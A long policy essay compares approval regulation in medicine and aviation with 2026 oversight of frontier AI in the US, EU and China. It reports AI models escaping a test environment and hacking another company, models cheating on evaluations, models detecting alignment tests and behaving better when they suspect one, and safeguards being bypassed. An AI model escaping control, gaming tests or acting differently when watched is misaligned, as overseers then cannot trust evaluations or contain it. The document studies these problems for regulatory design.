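A regulator that decides every case separately repeats a lot of work and may treat similar firms differently. The FDA avoided this by applying the special controls it set for IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease, to every later device of the same type.

In November 2022 the FDA cleared a rival product, AEYE-DS, by comparing it with IDx-DR. Innolitics' copy of the file describes a trial that enrolled 531 people. Among those with usable results, the software detected the disease in 53 of the 57 who had it (93%) and correctly gave a negative result for 370 of the 405 who did not (91%).

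The special controls set no minimum for accuracy, so AEYE, the second applicant, could use different thresholds. Its sensitivity goal was 82%, lower than the 85% in the IDx-DR trial, but its specificity goal was higher, at 87% instead of 82.5%. AEYE also had to meet a stricter standard of proof, because the whole confidence interval had to lie above the goal. IDx-DR's interval for sensitivity started at 81.9%, so under this rule it would narrowly have missed even AEYE's lower goal. The flexibility did no obvious harm here, though a reader who compared only the sensitivity goals would think the standard had slipped.

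These controls suited a second product because they specify the evidence a manufacturer must provide, such as confidence intervals and tests of operator training, without mentioning IDx-DR's camera or algorithm. They also made updates cheaper. In 2021 the FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR without another clinical trial, according to Innolitics. Most of the changes affected how operators take and submit pictures, so the company tested whether untrained people could still take good pictures.

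### Guidance for air taxis before the first certificate

The FAA wrote general guidance much earlier. It published a draft for powered-lift aircraft in June 2024, three months after the final criteria for Joby's air taxi, and dated the final version 18 July 2025. FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance* reports that the agency based the guidance on its work with Joby, Archer and other developers. No such aircraft had yet met the criteria or carried passengers.

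The guidance covers battery-powered aircraft carrying up to six passengers and weighing up to 12,500 pounds. Following it is an accepted way to meet the special class rules, but a manufacturer may propose another. The FAA can also set stricter requirements for a design with unusual features. This approach is sensible because it gives applicants with familiar layouts a predictable list of requirements without requiring the FAA to foresee every layout.

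Beta Technologies, another developer, counted 20 to 25 significant changes between the draft and the final version. The draft required any aircraft that carried passengers to meet the "increased performance" level, which includes being able to climb away after a serious failure. The final version lets the manufacturer choose whether to meet that level. Beta welcomed the flexibility, but the change protects passengers less than Europe's rule does, and the FAA had no service record to show that the lower level was enough.

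Other changes made the requirements stricter. The draft had treated propellers used for vertical lift like any others, and the FAA added requirements on fatigue and damage. If the agency had written the draft into binding regulations, it would have needed a new rulemaking to add them.

### Closing the gene therapy committee

Special review can also continue after it is no longer needed. In the early years of gene therapy, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee debated each proposed trial in public. Researchers also had to satisfy the FDA, and they sent both agencies their protocols, annual reports and reports of serious harm.

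The NIH ended this arrangement gradually. In 2016, on the advice of the Institute of Medicine, it narrowed the criteria for choosing which trials the committee would discuss in public. The FDA approved three gene therapies in 2017, which BioNews' *Special rules for US gene therapy trials relaxed* mentions as a sign of the field's progress. In April 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and stopped requiring researchers to send it their protocols and reports (Dev and Pierce, in *NIH Publishes Final Changes to the NIH Guidelines*). The NIH renamed the committee, which now advises on emerging biotechnologies in general.

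Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Young that it was time to stop reviewing every protocol, because the FDA and local ethics boards could monitor safety. He still wanted a public forum for new kinds of risk. This distinction makes sense because a national committee may notice something in the first trial of its kind but adds little by the hundredth.

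The NIH also closed its database of gene therapy trials, which is harder to defend. Duplicate reports burdened researchers, but the agencies could have shared one system. The deaths in 2025 involved two Sarepta therapies that used the same virus, and the press revealed one of the deaths. A public record of serious harm across all trials might have helped outsiders notice such a pattern sooner.

### When a field is ready for general rules

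If a regulator writes general rules early, it has only one or two designs to learn from and may turn the first applicant's choices into requirements for everyone. Later firms have to copy those choices or argue for an exception. If the regulator waits, each firm has to negotiate from the beginning, and the makers of the AW609 tiltrotor were still negotiating after 25 years.

The FDA generalised too early about Sarepta's virus. In June 2025 it gave the virus a "platform technology designation", which can let a company reuse evidence about a shared component when applying for approval of its next product. This was the first such designation, according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*. The FDA revoked it on 18 July because, after patient deaths, it no longer had enough evidence that several drugs could use the virus safely.

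One sign that a field is ready for general rules is that regulators keep writing nearly the same criteria for different designs. The FAA's criteria for Joby's and Archer's aircraft were very similar, but this is weak evidence because the agency wrote both within a few months and may have reused its own text. The evidence would be stronger if designs from several firms had gone through testing without the FAA having to add requirements.

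Experience in service is better evidence that a field is ready for general rules. It is probably ready when the existing criteria already cover the failures being reported, and when there has been enough use to calculate failure rates for more than one design. The tests should also be settled, so that two laboratories testing the same product get the same result. The first industry standard for aircraft lithium batteries came out before that point, and its tests left out the ground wire.

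By these signs, software that screens for diabetic eye disease was ready for general rules within a few years, because a trial of several hundred people can measure its accuracy directly. Air taxis are not ready yet, because none has a service record. Gene therapy is partly ready. Regulators know how to review a trial, but they cannot assume a virus that was safe in one group of patients will be safe in another.

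If a field is partly ready for general rules, the regulator can start with guidance that firms may depart from if they justify it, as the FAA did. It can then make parts of the guidance binding as service records accumulate, starting with the requirements that have caused the fewest disputes and exceptions. It should still keep a route for individual decisions, because some later product will not fit the general rules either.

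## How frontier AI is checked before release today

As of December 2026, a developer in the United States can release a frontier AI system without anyone's permission. State laws require it to publish its safety plans, and government scientists test the models it agrees to share. The European Union can order a model off the market. China requires companies to pass tests and file with the government before they offer a chatbot to the public.

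Of these arrangements, only China's is approval regulation, with both a compulsory test and a veto before release. Its tests mostly cover offensive or illegal content.

### What developers must publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024, before any law required one. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

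The firm writes the criteria, runs the tests and decides whether its own model passed. It can also change the criteria. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition makes this understandable, but an aeroplane manufacturer may not relax the stall requirement because a competitor's aeroplane has poor stall behaviour.

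Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required firms that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a firm with a weak framework can comply by following it.

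New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mostly match what the industry already did.

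Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large developers, so for the first time a state will not have to rely on a developer's own account of whether it kept its promises.

Whether a developer must report an incident depends heavily on how the law defines one. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so this one probably did not qualify. A report published at release would also have come too late, because the incident happened during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

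### Who may test

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test frontier models before release by agreement with the developers. Neither can demand a model or delay a launch. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but these are also voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

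Voluntary tests can still make products safer. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to cooperate, because the repair was quick and the flaws could have embarrassed it. A finding that called for a six-month delay would be a much harder test of the voluntary arrangement.

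Mandatory testing would help only if the testers could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI evaluation before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have almost no effect if CAISI were understaffed.

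In the European Union, the AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has such risk. Developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until those exist, developers can rely on a code of practice published in July 2025. A developer that does not sign it has to show compliance in another way.

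The code therefore works much like a means of compliance in aviation. Signatories define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and commit not to proceed if a model exceeds it. They normally bring in independent evaluators, and must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, or an interim report if the full one is delayed. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it may evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is inadequate or it suspects a systemic risk.

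### Who may block a release

The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than any single fine under SB 53. But the model normally reaches the public before the Commission decides, so these powers do not amount to approval before release.

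Under China's rules of August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if its generative AI service is open to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. The agency's published list of accepted services had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

A technical document of February 2024 put numbers on the assessment, and a national standard on similar lines replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document includes these thresholds:

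| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last row is a sensible addition, because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The samples are also large enough that a service giving acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% threshold.

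However, a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome remarks, but it would be absurd for instructions on making a biological weapon. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. China thus has approval regulation, but it is aimed mainly at what chatbots say.

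The United States has no such procedure, yet a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. According to Roll Call, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The government had used an export law as an emergency measure, with no published criteria for imposing or lifting the controls.

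### The proposals in Washington

Several American proposals would replace this improvisation with a defined power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who would check | Who could stop a model, and why | Kind of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Third-party auditors | A court, to enforce the developer's duties | Disclosure and audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Auditors and licensed verifiers hired by the developer | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Disclosure and audit, with an emergency stop |
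| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Not the bill's main concern | The Department of Homeland Security, in emergencies such as loss of control | Emergency stop |
| Senate draft (September) | Still in dispute | The government, for models it judges unsafe | Possibly approval regulation |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Registered evaluators whom developers may pay | A federal judge, for an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Disclosure and audit, with a court-ordered stop |
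| Amodei's plan (November) | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the firms | The government, for risky training | Close to approval regulation |

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. They would also have to report incidents and submit to third-party audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The bill would make CAISI permanent in law, but its guidelines would be voluntary.

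The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but said a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

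The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties, and each tier adds to the one below:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before or when releasing it. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
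- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must also publish a framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over that period must also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

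The bill would treat any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if it hurt no one, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That could become a problem if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

Registration resembles a licence in that a large developer could not legally develop or release a frontier model without it. The developer would have to give names, addresses and owners on the form, but no information about safety.

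The verifiers are the most important addition. The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA weighs benefits and risks similarly, but a drug's risks fall mostly on the patients it may help, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the model. The test could also permit a great deal of risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass on simple arithmetic, because its expected damage is $10 billion.

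The verifier must report at least every six months but doesn't have to report before each release, so a developer could launch a new model between reports. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. Even if everyone met their deadlines, some developers might have no verifier for about 18 months after the bill became law.

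### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. "Imminent" means "present or impending".

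A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. If the Secretary used all 30, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. This schedule may be too short for a dispute about a model's hidden capabilities.

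Developers also have reason to worry, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. An official could therefore keep a product off the market for weeks because of a mistaken preliminary judgement. The limit on repeating an order without new facts is a useful protection against this.

This procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not again use export controls to stop a model for that reason, though officials might still be able to use them if they gave a different reason, such as foreign access to technology.

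The bill has won over some critics of the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised it for covering only a handful of companies and sparing start-ups. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override of state laws and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second complaint is mostly right. The bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, but it has no equivalent channel for other violations and does not protect employees from retaliation.

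### The shutdown bill and the Senate draft

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. A firm without a working switch could be fined $2 million a day, and one that defied an order $20 million.

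Carson called the bill a "commonsense safeguard", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said it closed a gap in the law. One objection is that a switch helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and the bill's main provisions do not require tests that would reveal it. A developer also cannot switch off copies of a model that other people hold. The bill would also clash with the FRONTIER Act, which makes the Commerce Secretary's power exclusive unless another law expressly refers to it. If Congress passed both, it would have to decide which department is in charge.

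A Senate bill might come closer to approval regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that three senators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The three senators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

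They had not published a text by mid-September and were still negotiating in October. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want a larger government role in reviewing models than has been offered in the talks. Whether the result counts as approval regulation depends on whether the government must also test each model before release.

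An older Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is closer to an FDA-style rule than anything in the FRONTIER Act, although having to take a test is a weaker requirement than having to pass it.

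### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the coverage. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to stop the model.

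The threshold is close to the FRONTIER Act's. Under the Act, however, the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the final order later, while Anthropic would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. Anthropic's preference is understandable, since it had lost two products to export controls that summer after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls". Requiring a judge's approval first is a good safeguard against arbitrary orders, but it is poorly suited to a danger that could spread in hours.

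Anthropic described its proposals as "sensible policies". TechCrunch objected that the listed dangers were quite different from the hacking incidents that had recently worried the industry. None of those incidents appears to have caused mass deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the government might have struggled to show a judge that harm on that scale was imminent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This plan is unusual in putting a check before internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. The wait is useful only if someone tests the model during it and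 certain results would extend it.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to control. His suspicion is reasonable, since costly rules can keep out smaller rivals, and it is a good reason to look closely at who has to comply. But a rule limited to the few largest developers would burden Anthropic more than any start-up.

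### Who pays the evaluators

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. TechCrunch doubted that this condition would keep payments from influencing the evaluation. If a developer can hire a different evaluator the next year, it can influence the result without tying payment to it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the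 factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

The FRONTIER Act has some protections against lenient verifiers. Each verifier must send its report to the government at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot ask for a softer draft first. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules, and can revoke a verifier's licence if the models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected. But people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the threat of losing a licence would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

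Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can update their methods faster than legislators can amend a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no independent market exists yet, so the government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private firms it has approved. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessment might be quicker and more independent.

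The case for starting with the government seems stronger. There are so few developers that a verifier could lose a fifth of its market by losing one customer, and it would know this when writing its report. If the government cannot hire enough experts, it could still collect a fee from each developer and choose the verifier itself. The FDA charges the firms it reviews, but a firm that dislikes its reviewers cannot take its application to another agency.

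### State laws and the next Congress

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors aimed this provision at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The provision did not list whistleblower protections, so California's would probably have survived.

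The technology industry wants a single national rule. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

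On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would keep state laws in force where they protect people more than the federal law does. This addresses the safety groups' main objection but gives the industry much less of what it wanted. It would also let states keep trying stricter rules while the federal system is untested. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one.

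## Where earlier certification methods fit frontier AI and where they fail

Most of the bills before Congress stop short of approval regulation, and there is a respectable argument that they should. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let approval regulation work in medicine: the regulator can identify the product and the firms, the tests measure the risk, and the regulator can see both the testing and the development. In 2024 they thought frontier AI probably did not meet these conditions, but that new policies or changes in the industry might close the gap. Events since then have made the testing problem look worse and some of the others look easier to solve.

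### An identifiable product

A drug regulator approves a molecule, and an aviation regulator approves a design that inspectors can compare with the actual aircraft. Because every patient takes the same molecule, the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients as evidence about one product.

A frontier AI system is harder to treat as one fixed product. Its core is a large file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training and which determine how the model responds. Anyone who holds the weights can alter them with further training, known as fine-tuning. A customer can also connect the model to new tools without changing the weights. Either change can make a fairly harmless system dangerous, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

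*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by the severe dangers they *could* pose, because some precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. It acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation. Legislators have mostly defined these models by the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure but doesn't account for whatever people add to a model afterwards.

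Defenders of approval can reply that medicine's categories are partly legal inventions too. Congress and the FDA had to define an "investigational new drug" before anyone could regulate one. A licence for AI could cover a stated combination of weights, software and safeguards and list the permitted changes, as do the plans the FDA accepts for medical software. This would probably work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer controls every part, but it would not work for a model whose weights other people hold.

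The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA methods translate best to particular applications, where a regulator can check whether the product is safe and does its job. Listing every possible harm of a general-purpose model in advance might be impossible, and the institute thought financial regulation might be a better guide for those models. The eye-screening software IDx-DR supports the argument about applications, because the FDA could test it on the one task it performs. But a rule that covered only applications would not have applied to the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which were still being tested.

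### Identifiable firms

The FDA deals with a "sponsor", the firm that submits the evidence for a drug and takes responsibility for it, even if someone else discovered the molecule. In aviation, the holder of the type certificate has a similar role.

Frontier AI mostly meets this condition for now, because few firms can afford to train the most capable models. Carpenter and Ezell warned that cheaper methods could let many smaller organisations do so. They also pointed out that the firm offering a model to the public may not be the one that trained it. That firm may choose the safeguards but lack the expertise and inside information to test them. Medicine relies on doctors and the threat of lawsuits to control how people use an approved drug. Off-label prescribing shows that this control is loose, but AI has no profession comparable to doctors.

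One response is to hold each firm responsible for the part it controls. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts and recommends requiring one approval for the model and another for applications in high-risk areas. The institute acknowledged that the cost of compliance could entrench large companies, and suggested lighter requirements for small ones with fewer users. Lighter requirements make sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less sense for a model that could help a single user make a weapon.

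### Tests that measure risk

Drug reviewers can name most of the likely harms and estimate their probability from large samples. Nobody has well-established indicators for catastrophic harm from AI, and Carpenter and Ezell considered this perhaps the most important obstacle to certifying AI the way drugs are certified. Evidence from 2026 also shows that models become too capable for the tests to measure and that they recognise when they are being tested.

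METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The test had so few tasks hard enough for the model that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator enforcing a licence limit of 24 hours could not have told whether the model exceeded it.

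METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. Test designers therefore have to keep producing longer and more expensive tests, and AI has not yet taken over this work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

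Models also sometimes cheat on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI described its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating on a hacking test makes a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator that believed the score would err towards caution. But cheating on a test of whether a model follows instructions would make it look more obedient than it is, so the regulator would be too lenient.

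### Models that recognise a test

A stall test works partly because an aeroplane cannot detect that it is being tested. By contrast, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

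There is less evidence about whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits, a judge model connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that the company had given little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a regulator would need this information to interpret the audit.

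Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), tested the related model Fable 5.2 directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Given the chance to take a forbidden shortcut, the model did so in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice called it very tentative. Still, an inspector who announced the test would have underestimated the cheating rate by a factor of about five.

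If a model can tell when it is being tested, a clean test record could be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But suppose, pessimistically, that it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one 96% of the time. Only 40 of the tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the limit rises to 3/40, or 7.5%. To get back to 0.3%, the tester would need 25,000 tests.

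Regulators have already dealt with products that can detect when they are being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added tests on real roads. But investigators could look for Volkswagen's software in the code because engineers had written it on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

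The closest equivalent of a road test is examining what a model does in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell also mention studying a model's internal workings, an approach that does not depend entirely on the model behaving well. Both are worth requiring, but neither fully replaces a road test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

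Supporters of approval argue more convincingly that good tests often come after the duty to test. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The history partly supports her. The 1906 drug law let the government act only after a drug was on sale. Congress required review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, while scientists were still developing the modern clinical trial. A regulator can therefore start with imperfect tests, provided it does not treat a pass as proof of safety.

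### Testing that the regulator can see

A company cannot easily test a drug on people in secret, because it has to notify the FDA first, and hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians usually take part. Banking supervision is even more intrusive. Carpenter and Ezell noted that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

AI developers can run most of their tests in private. Outsiders get access by agreement, and by December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details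 could help other developers go faster.

The main problem here is that METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. Redaction matters less, since METR did see the evidence and the FAA also keeps open issue papers secret. The FDA can inspect a drug company's data and systems by law. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same power, and this is probably the easiest of the conditions for it to meet.

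Paying enough people to use that power would be harder. Smith observed in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and universities. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a regulator with funding comparable to those for aviation or nuclear power, partly from fees on large developers. It cited Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

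### Development that the regulator can see

Hiding a new drug from the authorities is difficult because patients need licensed doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it. An AI developer could in principle train a model and use it internally without telling anyone, but the largest training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that data centre owners could notice and report them. Carpenter and Ezell considered such reporting a promising way to detect unannounced models, though more efficient training would make it less effective and a developer could move to a country with looser rules. They saw some reason for optimism about foreign competition because Europe, which once had weaker drug regulation than the United States, moved towards the American standard instead of undercutting it.

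Observing a product's development matters more for AI than for medicine. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could copy a model's weights before its developer decides whether to release it. In 2026, models also caused trouble outside the laboratory during testing.

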